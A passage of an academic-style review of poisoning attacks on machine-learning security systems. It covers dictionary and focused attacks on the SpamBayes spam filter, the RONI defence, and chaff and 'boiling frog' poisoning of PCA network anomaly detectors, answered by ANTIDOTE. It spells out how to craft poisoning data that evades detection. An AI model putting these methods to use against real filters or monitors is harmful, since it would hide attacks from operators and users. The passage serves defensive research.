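Expiring signatures would limit how long a mistake lasts without delaying the first response to a worm. But the attacker could repeat the attack, and a worm still spreading could get in again each time its signature expired. At the interval Kim and Karp expected, Autograph might take up to ten minutes to replace the signature, even with enough samples already in the pool. Regularly rechecking signatures against current traffic would be more selective. It could catch a signature for today's date within hours, but not one that always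 blocks only a small share of visits.

A person could recognise many allergic signatures at a glance, especially one that was just a date, but review takes time. Kim and Karp simulated a worm similar to Code Red that infected fewer than 1% of vulnerable machines in the first 66 minutes, but more than 25% within 150 minutes. A review that held back a signature from the 66th minute to the 150th would let the worm reach about a quarter of the machines. Faster worms leave less time for review. Chung and Mok cited an estimate that, for a worm probing 40 addresses a second, filters at the 100 largest internet providers would have to respond within ten minutes to protect 90% of vulnerable machines.

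The defender could instead use each signature immediately and have someone review it afterwards. This would keep the response fast, but a bad signature would lock out legitimate users until the reviewer found it. If an attacker had created hundreds of signatures that each blocked a little traffic, the reviewer would have to separate them from the genuine ones and remove them all.

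## Dictionary and focused attacks on SpamBayes

An attacker can also make a spam filter block legitimate mail by filling spam with words from ordinary correspondence. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) demonstrated this on SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019), a textbook chapter on the attack, lists BogoFilter, SpamAssassin's learning component, and the filter in Mozilla's Thunderbird mail program as using the same learning algorithm.

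Stern, Mason and Shepherd had tried the idea four years earlier, in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers* (2004). They took a public collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams, and added to every spam 102 words drawn at random from a list of the 1,000 most common English words. A simple filter trained on the result still caught all the spam, but the added words reduced the share of flagged messages that were spam from 85% to 67%. That works out to about 235 legitimate messages wrongly flagged, up from about 87.

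Stern and colleagues saw no immediate danger, because all the most active spammers would have to take part, and any who didn't would get more of their own mail delivered than those who did. A filter already trained on plenty of clean mail would also change only slowly. Graham-Cumming (2006) reviewed this and other attempts in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* and concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

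Nelson and colleagues showed that one attacker could cause the damage alone by sending a small number of messages, each containing tens of thousands of words. Their attacks use ideas similar to those in Newsome and colleagues' correlated outlier attack.

### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes breaks each message, including its headers, into tokens. It notes which tokens occur but not how often. It then gives each token a raw score

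P = (n_S/N_S) / (n_S/N_S + n_H/N_H)

where N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training set, and n_S and n_H are the numbers of each that contain the token. A token found only in ham scores 0, and one found only in spam scores 1.

Raw scores are unreliable for rare tokens, since a word that has turned up once, in a spam, would score 1. SpamBayes therefore mixes the raw score with a neutral value of 0.5, which by default counts for as much as one message:

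q = (0.5 + nP) / (1 + n)

Here n is the number of training messages that contain the token. A token seen in one spam and no ham now scores 0.75, and one seen in 100 spams and no ham scores about 0.995.

To score a new message, SpamBayes uses at most 150 of its tokens. It picks those with scores farthest from 0.5 and ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines the scores by Fisher's method, a standard way of merging the results of independent statistical tests. For k tokens, the method gives the probability that k random numbers between 0 and 1 would have a product at least as small as the product of the k scores:

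S = 1 − F(−2 Σ ln q)

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. If most tokens point to spam, their scores are close to 1, the product is not unusually small, and S is close to 1. SpamBayes repeats the calculation with 1 − q in place of q to get H, which is close to 1 if most tokens point to ham. The message score is

I = (1 + S − H) / 2

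and runs from 0 (ham) to 1 (spam). By default, SpamBayes labels a message ham if its score is 0.15 or less, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" if it is in between.

Some mail programs put unsure messages in a separate folder and others leave them in the inbox. Either way, the user has to sort through them. Nelson and colleagues therefore considered a ham labelled unsure nearly as bad as a ham labelled spam.

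### What a hundred messages can change

Suppose the training set holds 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and a word appears in 20 of the hams and 2 of the spams. Its raw score is 0.09. An attacker then sends 101 messages that contain the word, and the recipients mark them all as spam. The word now occurs in 103 of 5,101 spams, and its raw score rises to 0.83.

A word in 500 hams and 50 spams also starts with a score of 0.09, but the same attack raises it only to 0.23 because the filter already has so much evidence about it. A word new to the filter is the easiest to change, going from no influence to a score of 0.995. The attacker therefore gains most from rare words, but needs a great many of them because any one is unlikely to appear in a given email.

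By the formulas above, a message of ten words that each occur in 20 hams and 2 spams scores below 0.001 before the attack. If the attack messages contain six of the ten words, the score rises to about 0.57, and SpamBayes labels the message unsure. If they contain eight, the score rises to about 0.92, and the message goes to the spam folder.

### Choosing the words

Nelson and colleagues considered an organisation that filters mail for many users, trains its filter on everyone's mail and retrains it regularly, for example weekly. They assumed that the attacker could get messages into the training data and write anything in the body, but could not choose the headers. They also assumed that every attack message would be labelled spam.

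Careful labelling doesn't protect the filter, because the attack messages really are spam and can include an ordinary advertisement. Barreno thought only the most sophisticated users would have any idea whether a particular spam might harm the filter. A user who trains only on the filter's mistakes is harder to attack, because each attack message must first get past the current filter. The researchers expected attackers to be able to write such messages, but their experiments added every attack message to the training set.

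The attacker wants the next legitimate message to get the highest possible score but may know little about what it will say. Nelson and colleagues represent the attacker's knowledge as a set of probabilities, one for each word that might appear. The best attack message is the one that achieves

max E[I_a(m)]

where a is the set of words in the attack message, m is the next legitimate message, and I_a(m) is the score that m receives after the filter has trained on a as spam. E denotes the average over all the messages the attacker thinks possible.

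Adding a word to the attack message raises that word's score and doesn't affect the scores of other words. Nelson and colleagues also argued that raising a word's score can never lower the score of a message that contains it. If so, adding a word can't lower the expected score, and the best attack message would contain every possible word.

Nelson later qualified this argument. SpamBayes uses only some of a message's tokens, so changing one token's score can change which tokens count, and raising a score can occasionally lower the total. Including every word is the best attack on a simplified version of the filter and generally a good one on the real filter.

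No real message can contain every possible string of characters, but an attacker who knows only the victim's language can approximate such a message with a dictionary of that language. The Berkeley group classed this dictionary attack as an indiscriminate availability attack. The attacker wants the filter to flag so much legitimate mail that users either switch it off or search their spam folders for lost messages, and in both cases see the attacker's spam.

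The focused attack is a targeted availability attack that aims to make the filter block a particular legitimate message. For example, a company bidding for a contract could send the customer spam that mentions a rival's name, products and employees, so that the customer's filter blocks the rival's bid. An attacker who knows exactly what the target message will say can leave out all other words, since they have no effect on that message's score. The attack message can then be as short as an ordinary email.

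Many attackers would know more than the victim's language but would not know the text of a particular email. Word frequencies in similar writing could help them choose a shorter or more effective word list. Nelson and colleagues tried this with postings to Usenet, a network of online discussion groups, but did not determine how to find the best list of a given length.

### The dictionary attack on real mail

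The experiments used a public collection of 92,189 messages compiled for the 2005 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). Its legitimate mail came from the energy company Enron, whose emails became public after investigators subpoenaed them. Nelson and colleagues drew training sets of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and tested the poisoned filters on messages they had kept out of training.

SpamBayes misclassified 36% of ham when 1% of its training set (101 messages) consisted of attack emails containing the 90,000 most common Usenet words. In Nelson's later version of the experiment, the figure was 37% for this list and 18% for the Aspell spelling dictionary, which has 98,568 words. The Usenet list was more effective because it includes the slang and common misspellings that people use in email. Its 25,000 most common words alone caused 19% of ham to be misclassified. A simulated ideal attack,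 which used every possible word, caused 96% to be misclassified.

Nelson also reported how the errors divided between "spam" and "unsure" for smaller training sets of about 1,000 messages. The table gives the results for ham when attack messages made up 1% of the training set.

| Words in the attack messages | Ham labelled ham | Ham labelled unsure | Ham labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
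| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet list | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

The dictionary attack also made SpamBayes catch more spam. The filter labelled at least 98% of spam correctly under the attack, compared with 80% without it, when it was unsure about most of the rest. A spammer who uses the attack therefore gets less mail through until the victims give up on the filter.

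The 1% figure is a share of messages rather than tokens, and attack messages were much longer than clean ones. When attack messages made up 2% of the training set, those built from the Usenet list contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all 10,000 clean messages together, and those built from the Aspell dictionary contained 7 times as many. These ratios imply that the average clean message had fewer than 300 tokens and that an attack message was more than 300 times as long.

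A filter could refuse to learn from very long messages. Fewer than 1% of the hams in the collection had more than 5,000 tokens. Its compilers had removed many attachments, however, so real mail may contain more long messages. Nelson objected that an attacker could split the dictionary into shorter messages. This would work, but it would take many more messages. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, the attacker would need 18 messages to cover the 90,000-word list once and 1,818 to include each word 101 times, which is about 15% of the training set instead of 1%. The 25,000-word list would take 505 messages, or about 5%.

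### Blocking a single message

To test the focused attack, Nelson and colleagues used a training set of 5,000 messages, half of them spam, and picked 20 legitimate emails at random as targets. They simulated an attacker who guesses each word of the target with a fixed probability and sends 300 attack messages. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, SpamBayes changed its label for 60% of the targets.

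The paper describes these 300 messages as 16% of the original training set, but 300 is 6% of 5,000. Barreno's dissertation repeats the 16% for a training set of 10,000, where the correct figure is 3%.

The scoring formulas show why an attack can succeed when the attacker guesses only some of the target's words. A word that occurs in 10 of the 2,500 hams and 1 of the 2,500 spams has a smoothed score of 0.125. After the 300 attack messages, its score rises to 0.963 if the attacker guessed it. If not, the score falls slightly, to 0.117, because the word now occurs in a smaller share of the spam. A message made up of ten such words starts with a score below 0.01. Three correct guesses raise this to about 0.35, in the unsure range, and seven raise it to about 0.93, in the spam range. Nelson and colleagues saw the same pattern when they plotted the word scores of three real targets before and after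 an attack, with the scores of guessed words rising a lot and the others falling a little.

Fewer attack messages have less effect. In the same set-up, with half the words guessed, 100 attack messages changed the target's label only 32% of the time.

In later tests, Nelson found the attack considerably stronger. These tests used training sets of 10,000 messages and only targets with more than 100 tokens. The attacker knew a fixed share of each target's words, so the number of known words no longer varied by chance. When the attacker knew half the words, 101 attack messages were enough to get the target misclassified more than 90% of the time. Nelson thought these results represented the attack more accurately, but the tests left out short emails.

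The effect of a focused attack depends largely on how the victim handles messages marked unsure. In tests with training sets of about 1,000 messages and attack messages making up 1%, SpamBayes classified 65% of the target messages as unsure and 5% as spam when the attacker knew 30% of their words. When the attacker knew every word, it classified 86% as spam. An attacker with a rough idea of the message can therefore often keep it out of the inbox, but a user who regularly checks the unsure folder would still find it.

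### Attack messages that users leave in the inbox

Both attacks rely on users marking the attacker's messages as spam. *Misleading Learners* (Nelson et al., 2009) added a third, which works when users don't mark the messages and the filter learns from them as ham. Its purpose is to get the attacker's later spam into the inbox, so it is an integrity attack.

Nelson's dissertation calls the messages pseudospam. Each combines harmless text, such as a passage from a newspaper, a book or a legitimate email, with headers like those on the attacker's real spam. Some users won't bother to report a harmless article as spam. If the filter trains on whatever they leave in the inbox, it learns to treat the headers as a sign of ham. The attacker's advertisements then get lower spam scores because they have similar headers.

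To test this, Nelson attached the header of one spam message to the texts of many legitimate emails. Before the attack, SpamBayes failed to label about 10% of spam with that header as spam. After it trained on a set in which 1% of the messages were pseudospam labeled as ham, that figure rose to more than 80%. The filter still sent spam with other headers to the spam folder, and the attack hardly affected legitimate mail.

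Nelson considered this scenario less convincing than the other two because it depends on users failing to report unsolicited mail. If they do report it, the attack on the chosen header fails, but SpamBayes becomes worse at identifying ordinary spam. The share it labelled ham or unsure rose to nearly 15% as the number of attack messages grew.

Graham-Cumming had tried a different way to get spam through, using messages that each contained a single random eight-letter word and that the filter correctly learned as spam. Each message adds to the number of spams without adding to the count of any real spam word, which lowers the filter's estimate of how often each real spam word appears in spam. The effect was tiny, and it took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spams past a simple filter. Graham-Cumming noted that the owner could stop the attack by deleting rarely seen words from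 the filter's records.

### Testing each message before learning from it

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). Before the filter learns from a new message, the defender trains one small filter with the message and another without it, then compares how well they classify other labelled mail. If the message causes too many extra errors, the defender leaves it out of the training set.

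In the first trial, they drew 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from the existing mail, and repeated this five times for each message they checked. They checked 120 ordinary spams and 15 repetitions of each of seven variants of the dictionary attack. On average, every dictionary message made the filter lose at least 6.8 correctly labelled hams, while no ordinary spam made it lose more than 4.4. Any limit between these figures would have caught all the dictionary messages and rejected none of the ordinary spams.

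The small training sets make it easy to distinguish a dictionary message from ordinary spam. A filter trained on only 20 messages has no data on most of the words in a new email, so it ignores them. If it is then trained on one dictionary message labeled as spam, each previously unknown word in that message gets a score of 0.75 and counts as evidence of spam. An ordinary spam message changes the scores of far fewer words.

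RONI failed to distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary spam. A focused attack raises the scores of words in one future email, but RONI's test messages come from mail that has already arrived. Unless these test messages share many words with the target email, the attack message hardly affects them, and the defender measures little harm.

Nelson followed this with a larger trial, using pools of about 1,000 messages and training and test sets of 100 messages each. Nelson set the limit for acceptable harm at three standard deviations below the median effect of 50 messages from the existing pool. RONI again rejected every dictionary message. It rejected only 7% of focused attack messages when the attacker knew 10% of the target's words. This rose to 25% when the attacker knew all of them, because longer word lists overlap more with other mail. The table gives the share of targets that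 still reached the inbox as ham.

| Share of the target's words known | Without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

RONI saved about a fifth of the targets from the best-informed attackers, who would otherwise have blocked them all.

The defence also has drawbacks when nobody is attacking. In the larger trial, it rejected 2.8% of ham and 3.1% of ordinary spam. The filter's accuracy on ham fell from 98% to 95%, though its accuracy on spam rose from 80% to 87%. Training several filters for every incoming message takes a lot of computation. RONI may also slow learning, because a new type of spam can look harmful just by being unlike the spam the filter was trained on.

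The perfect result against dictionary attacks applies to messages that each contain a whole word list. An attacker who splits the list into shorter messages to get around a length limit also reduces the harm each one does by itself. RONI checks messages one at a time, so it might let these through, but Nelson's trials don't cover this case.

### Moving the thresholds and ignoring guessable words

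The second defence in the 2008 paper leaves the attack messages in the training set and adjusts the thresholds of 0.15 and 0.9. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both ham and spam. If spam still scores higher than ham, higher thresholds should separate the two again.

To choose the thresholds, Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on half of the training set and scored the other half. For any possible threshold t, they counted the spam messages that scored below it and the ham messages that scored above it, and computed

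g(t) = spam below t / (spam below t + ham above t)

The value of g rises from near 0 at low thresholds, where nearly all the misclassified messages are ham, to near 1 at high thresholds, where nearly all are spam. One version of the defence set the threshold between ham and unsure where g reached 0.05, and the threshold between unsure and spam where it reached 0.95. The other version used 0.10 and 0.90, which gives a narrower unsure range.

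With these thresholds, SpamBayes never labelled ham as spam, even when attack messages made up 10% of the training set, and it labelled only a moderate amount of ham as unsure. But it labelled almost all spam as unsure, even when attack messages made up just 1% of the training set. The defence therefore worked only for legitimate mail, although the paper's conclusion calls it successful. Users would still have to search through nearly all their spam to find the ham labelled unsure, so the attacker would have achieved much of the dictionary attack's aim.

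To make the attack less effective, Stern and colleagues had proposed estimating how easily a stranger could guess that a person uses a given word. The filter would move the scores of easily guessed words towards 0.5 and leave other scores, such as those of friends' names, unchanged. A dictionary attack would then have little effect, because it consists of words that anyone could guess. However, the filter would lose some useful evidence, and the method would offer less protection against a focused attacker who knows the names in the target message. Stern and colleagues did not test it.

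### The response from developers

The paper reached the SpamBayes mailing list within days of its publication. Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, noted that the dictionary attack closely resembled the one in the 2004 study, which Mason had co-written. Mason had not seen spammers use it in the four years since, though Nelson later printed a few real emails that looked like attempts. Mason also wondered how large the messages had to be, and suggested limiting the number of tokens the filter learns from each one.

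Such a limit is simpler than RONI and doesn't require training extra filters. As with a ban on long messages, an attacker could get around it only by sending many more messages. It would do nothing against the focused attack, which needs only a few hundred words per message.

Mason thought RONI might also be worth implementing against the less targeted attack. Van Gasse (2008), replying to *interesting paper*, already did something similar by intuition when training a filter by hand. A person could certainly spot a message containing a whole dictionary, but a focused attack message is much harder to recognise because it can be as short as other spam and carry a normal advertisement.

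### Later tests of impact-based filtering

Researchers later tested RONI against other attacks and with other learning systems. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) found that it generally worked against indiscriminate poisoning but missed most of the examples in targeted attacks. Their own attack, StingRay, was designed to be hard for RONI to detect. It uses correctly labelled examples that closely resemble normal training data, and it limits the damage to inputs other than the target, which is the damage RONI is meant to detect.

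Suciu and colleagues also tried a version of RONI that checks whether a training example affects the classification of the target itself, but StingRay evaded this too. The modified defence is also hard to use in practice because, as *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) points out, the defender has to know which inputs the attacker wants misclassified. A company waiting for bids on a contract might be able to guess, but most email users could not.

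RONI can also reject honest data. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) tested it in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on data kept on their own machines. The participants held different kinds of data and trained a model to recognise handwritten digits. The defender scored each participant by its effect on the model's performance on a test set of 10,000 images, balanced across the digits. Every participant except one honest one, whose data were images of the digit 1, received a negative score in every round. Rejecting all participants with negative scores would therefore have excluded the other honest participants along with the attackers. Nelson had worried that RONI would reject new types of spam for a similar reason, because useful data can increase errors on a test set that doesn't resemble them.

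The defender also needs some test messages that are known to be clean. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) notes that clean data may be expensive or impossible to collect, and that a defender with enough of it could train on it alone. An attacker who contaminates the trusted data can also undermine the defence. Nelson's larger trial used a trusted pool of about 1,000 messages. An organisation could reasonably check that many by hand once, but it would have to keep checking new ones as its mail changed.

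*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) criticises RONI for needing too many training runs for the information it provides, and for not specifying how to choose the subsets of data on which to test each example. Training SpamBayes only requires counting words, so repeated tests take far less computation than they would with a large neural network.

A targeted attack leaves no visible trace in a model's overall behaviour, which is why RONI failed against such attacks in 2008. To address this difficulty, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, propose using only a model trained on clean data to predict which inputs an attacker could most easily get misclassified, and giving those inputs extra protection.

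## Poisoning traffic anomaly detectors based on principal components

SpamBayes learns from mail that its users have sorted, but detectors that monitor a whole network usually have no labels. They treat most of last week's traffic as normal, so anyone who sent traffic that week influenced what counts as normal. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, showed how an attacker could use this to hide a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a victim with traffic. In the Berkeley group's terms, hiding an attack in this way is an integrity attack. The researchers targeted the detector proposed in *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* (Lakhina, Crovella and Diot, 2004), which uses principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of summarising data with many measurements.

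### Normal and residual traffic

An internet provider's backbone network connects a few large sites where customers' traffic enters and leaves. Traffic from one site to another follows a route over one or more links. The papers call all the traffic on a route an origin-destination flow, which combines many of the single connections that worm detectors examine. A flood on one route adds traffic to every link along it, but each link also carries traffic from many other routes, which can make the flood hard to see. Operators can easily measure the total traffic on each link, but not how much belongs to each route.

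Lakhina and colleagues noticed that traffic levels on a network's links rise and fall together in a few regular patterns. A flood breaks these patterns because it adds traffic only to the links on one route.

The detector starts with a table that has a row for each five-minute window of the past week and a column for each link. Each row is a point in a space with one axis per link. The detector subtracts the average of all the rows, then finds the direction in which the points vary most, called the first principal component. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. On Abilene, a backbone for American universities with 54 measured links, four components captured most of the variance.

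These first few components span the normal subspace. For a new set of link measurements x, the detector subtracts the average c and then the part that lies in the normal subspace. What remains is the residual:

r = (x − c) − Σ vₖ (vₖ · (x − c))

where v₁ to v_K are the K components in use and the sum runs over all of them. The detector raises an alarm if the squared length of r exceeds a threshold. It computes the threshold from the training data by a formula, the Q-statistic, which assumes that residuals follow a normal distribution. Rubinstein and colleagues assumed that the operator retrains the detector every week, because traffic patterns change.

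### Hiding a flood on one of two links

A network with two links and a detector that uses one principal component show how poisoning works. Suppose links A and B both carry 90 units of traffic at quiet times and 110 at busy times, and spend half the week in each state. The training points lie on a line along which B rises by one unit for every unit that A rises. Small fluctuations scatter real measurements around the line, so the detector raises an alarm only if a point is more than 10 units from it.

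The attacker wants to send a flood of 30 units over link B at a busy time. The measurements would then be 110 and 140, a point 21.2 units from the line, and the detector would raise an alarm.

The attacker therefore adds 20 units of chaff to link B at every busy time during the week before the flood. Chaff is extra traffic meant only to distort the detector's model of normal traffic. Traffic on link B now varies between 90 and 130 units while traffic on A still varies between 90 and 110, so the detector learns a steeper line on which B rises by two units for each unit on A. The attacker then stops adding chaff and sends the flood. The table compares the detector before and after the poisoning.

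| | Trained on clean traffic | Trained on a week of chaff |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the 30-unit flood from the line | 21.2 | 4.5 |
| Largest busy-time flood that raises no alarm | 14 | 42 |
| Distance of ordinary busy-time traffic from the line | 0 | 8.9 |

The chaff added an average of only 10% to the traffic on link B, but tripled the size of the flood that the attacker can hide. The gain comes partly from the change in the average and partly from the change in the line's direction. Each unit of flood now adds 0.45 to the distance from the line, down from 0.71.

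Poisoning also brings ordinary busy-time traffic close to the alarm threshold, because the detector's model of normal traffic now includes chaff at busy times. A small fluctuation could cause a false alarm.

### What the attacker knows

Rubinstein and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls customers' machines or a router at the site where the flood will enter the network. The attacker can add traffic but can't delay or remove anyone else's, and doesn't falsify the measurements that routers report. The researchers compared three such attackers with different amounts of information.

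An uninformed attacker knows nothing about the network's traffic. In each five-minute window, the attacker decides at random whether to send chaff, and whenever it does, it sends the same amount, θ.

A locally informed attacker can see how much traffic is on the link where the chaff enters, perhaps by intercepting the router's reports. This attacker uses a rule called Add-More-If-Bigger:

chaff = (max{0, y − α})^θ

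Here y is the current traffic on the link, α is usually its average, and θ sets the strength of the attack. The attacker sends nothing when traffic is below average. With θ = 1.2, the attacker adds about 16 units of chaff when traffic is 10 units above average, and about 36 when it is 20 units above.

Timing matters because PCA picks the directions in which traffic varies most. In the two-link example, link B's traffic is always 10 units above or below its average, a variance of 100. Sending 20 units of chaff half the time, at random, would raise the variance to 200. Sending the same amount only at busy times would raise it to 400, because the chaff would then widen the gap between busy and quiet times.

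A globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link for the whole training week, including traffic still to come, and can add chaff to any of them. No real attacker could do this. Rubinstein and colleagues included the case to find out how far such poisoning could go. The attacker wants to hide the largest possible flood without exceeding a fixed total of chaff. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so they replaced it with a simpler one:

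maximise ‖(X + A) R‖ while the total chaff in A is at most θ

X is the table of link traffic with the averages subtracted, A is the table of chaff to add, and R marks the links on the target route. Multiplying by R adds up the traffic on those links in each window, so the attacker tries to make this sum vary as much as possible. The simplification assumes that all components in the normal subspace have equal variance, which isn't true of real traffic.

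The solutions to the simpler problem put all the chaff on the links of the route that the flood will use. They never put chaff on a very busy route that already dominates the components and then send the flood along another route that shares some of its links, although an attacker might expect this to work better. The locally informed attacker therefore already uses the right route, and lacks only the information needed to time the chaff perfectly.

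### A week of poisoning on Abilene

Rubinstein and colleagues tested these attacks on traffic recorded on Abilene between March and September 2004. The network had 12 sites, 15 links between them and 144 routes. The 54 measurements covered both directions of each link, plus the traffic entering and leaving each site. The researchers trained the detector on the 20th week of data and tested it on the 21st, choosing these weeks because the detector missed the fewest floods in them.

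In each trial they added chaff to one route during the training week, then simulated a flood on that route in every five-minute window of the test week. They simulated each flood by setting the route's traffic to a fixed volume, chosen by Lakhina and colleagues' method. Repeating this for all 144 routes, with 2,016 windows each, gave about 290,000 floods. They measured chaff by how much it raised the average traffic on the links along the route.

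With no chaff, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. When chaff raised average link traffic by 10%, it missed 28% with the locally informed attack and 38% with the globally informed one. The uninformed attack had the smallest effect. The globally informed attacker could get more than 90% of floods through with 30% chaff, but that much extra traffic might attract attention.

An earlier abstract, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), reported a somewhat weaker effect. Add-More-If-Bigger raised the share of missed floods from 4% to 24% with 10% chaff, and doubled the original rate with 4% chaff.

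Rubinstein and colleagues pointed out that an attacker with a 28% chance of success could try again. But each failed attempt raises an alarm. Each simulated flood also lasted only one five-minute window, and a longer flood would have to escape detection in several windows in a row.

Poisoning makes it harder to separate floods from normal traffic at any threshold, so the operator can't solve the problem by lowering the threshold. Rubinstein and colleagues measured this by the probability that a flood leaves a larger residual than normal traffic. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. With 20% chaff from the locally informed attack, the detector's score was already close to 0.5.

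Nobody knew which windows in the recorded traffic were normal, so the researchers estimated false positives using only windows in which every route stayed close to a smoothed forecast of its traffic. The estimates therefore leave out legitimate but unusual traffic, which probably causes most false alarms in practice.

An attacker could send a large flood along two of the routes without poisoning the detector. Nelson measured how much the residual grows for each unit of traffic added to a route. The typical figure was above 1 for 99% of routes, since most routes cross several links and add traffic to each. The exceptions were the two routes between Chicago and Los Angeles, which lay close to the normal subspace in every week of the data. Poisoning gives the attacker a good chance on the other routes too.

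### Why more components don't help

Rubinstein and colleagues reported in 2008 that adding components to the detector didn't protect against their attacks, though an operator might hope that the extra components could capture the chaff without distorting the detector's model of real traffic.

This may be because PCA puts the directions with the most variance into the normal subspace, whether the variance comes from customers or from chaff. If the detector uses four components, chaff that doesn't follow any existing pattern needs more variance than the fourth-largest pattern in the traffic to get a component of its own. With ten components, it only has to exceed the tenth-largest, which takes less chaff. Once a component points along the attacker's route, the detector treats a flood on that route as normal variation.

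Adding components also leaves fewer directions in which a flood can produce a residual. In the two-link example, a detector with two components would have no residual and would never raise an alarm. The effect is less extreme in a larger network, because more directions remain and the threshold falls as the training residuals shrink. But a flood that lies entirely within the normal subspace adds nothing to the residual, so the detector cannot catch it at any threshold.

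Using fewer components doesn't remove the problem either. The two-link detector uses only one, and the chaff turns it towards the attacker's link.

### The boiling frog attack

A sudden 10% rise in traffic may be conspicuous, so Rubinstein and colleagues designed a slower attack. They called it Boiling Frog, after the folk tale that a frog will stay in a pan of water if the heat rises gradually. It works much like the gradual attack on the sphere detector.

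The detector trains on a week of clean traffic. The next week, the attacker sends a little chaff along the target route. The detector checks that week's traffic, discards any windows it flags as anomalous, and retrains on the rest. Most of the chaff gets through this check because there is so little of it, and the chaff that remains turns the normal subspace slightly towards the attacker's route. The retrained detector tolerates a little more chaff, so the attacker sends more the following week. After enough weeks, the attacker stops sending chaff and sends the flood.

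The weekly retraining starts from scratch, using only the previous week's traffic. Clean data from before the attack therefore can't limit how far the attack shifts the detector, unlike in a sphere detector that never discards old data.

Abilene's traffic changed too much from week to week for the detector to work reliably over a long period, even without an attack. Rubinstein and colleagues therefore simulated many weeks of traffic with the same daily and weekly cycles as the 20th week, plus random noise and occasional harmless surges. The detector should work well on such stable traffic, so they considered defeating it under these conditions strong evidence that the attack works.

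They tried four schedules, in which average traffic on the attacked links grew by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. After three weeks, the detector missed 50% of floods with 5% growth and more than 70% with 15% growth. Nelson reports that the miss rate also passed 50% within ten weeks on the 2% schedule.

The detector's filtering did little to stop the attack. On the three slower schedules, it discarded only about 5% of the chaff each week. On the fastest, it discarded much more at first, but the share fell to the same level after about a month because the detector had learned to accept the chaff.

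Rubinstein and colleagues contrasted the 5% schedule with the one-week attack, which had to raise traffic by roughly 18% to get half the floods through. Growth of 5% a week for three weeks leaves traffic almost 16% above its original level, so the attacker sends nearly as much chaff in the last week as in the one-week attack, and more over the three weeks together. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a short account of the same research, nevertheless describes the gradual attack as greatly reducing the volume of chaff. The gradual attack's advantage is that no week looks very different from the one before. The comparison is rough because the one-week tests used real traffic and the others used simulated traffic.

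In the same year, *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2009) applied the idea to anomaly detection in network coordinate systems, which give each machine a position that others can use to estimate the delay in reaching it.

### A detector that resists outliers

PCA is easy to poison because it picks the directions in which the data has the most variance. Variance depends on squared distances from the average, so a few extreme values can dominate it. Rubinstein and colleagues' detector, ANTIDOTE, replaces variance with a measure that extreme values hardly affect.

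This measure is the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from their own median. For the readings 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110, the MAD is 5 and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 7.9. If an attacker raises the last reading to 510, the standard deviation rises to 185, but the MAD is still 5. An attacker would have to control half the readings to push the MAD as high as they like.

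No efficient method finds the direction with the greatest MAD exactly, so ANTIDOTE uses an approximate method, PCA-GRID, which Croux and colleagues developed. It centres the data on a kind of median instead of the average, then starts from a trial direction and tests a range of angles between it and each axis in turn. It keeps the best direction and repeats the search over narrower ranges. This gives the first component. PCA-GRID then removes the variation along that direction and searches again for the next one.

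The alarm threshold needed to change too. Extreme residuals were more common than a normal distribution predicts, and with PCA-GRID the original formula set the threshold so low that the detector would have flagged far too much normal traffic. ANTIDOTE instead assumes a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values, and calculates

threshold = median + k × MAD

from the squared lengths of the training residuals. The constant k depends on the false positive rate the operator will accept. Since the formula uses medians, an attacker can't easily raise the threshold with a few very large residuals.

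Rubinstein and colleagues illustrated the difference with a globally informed attack that used 35% chaff on one route. The first component of ordinary PCA turned sharply towards the attacker's route, while PCA-GRID's turned only slightly.

In Nelson's account of the full tests, ANTIDOTE missed about half as many floods as the original detector for any amount of chaff. With 10% chaff from the locally informed attack, it was still close to ideal at telling floods from normal traffic, and it did better than the original detector on most of the 144 routes. Both detectors worked well on the remaining routes.

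ANTIDOTE was slightly worse than the original detector at separating floods from normal traffic when there was no chaff, so an operator who expects no poisoning loses little by using it. With 5% chaff, it was already better than the original.

ANTIDOTE also did better than the original detector against the boiling frog attack. With growth of 1% or 2% a week, it still missed fewer than 20% of floods after ten weeks. Against the two faster schedules, the share of missed floods rose for a few weeks and then fell, because as the chaff grew, ANTIDOTE flagged more of it as abnormal and left it out of the next week's training. The original detector instead accepted more of the chaff as the fastest attack went on.

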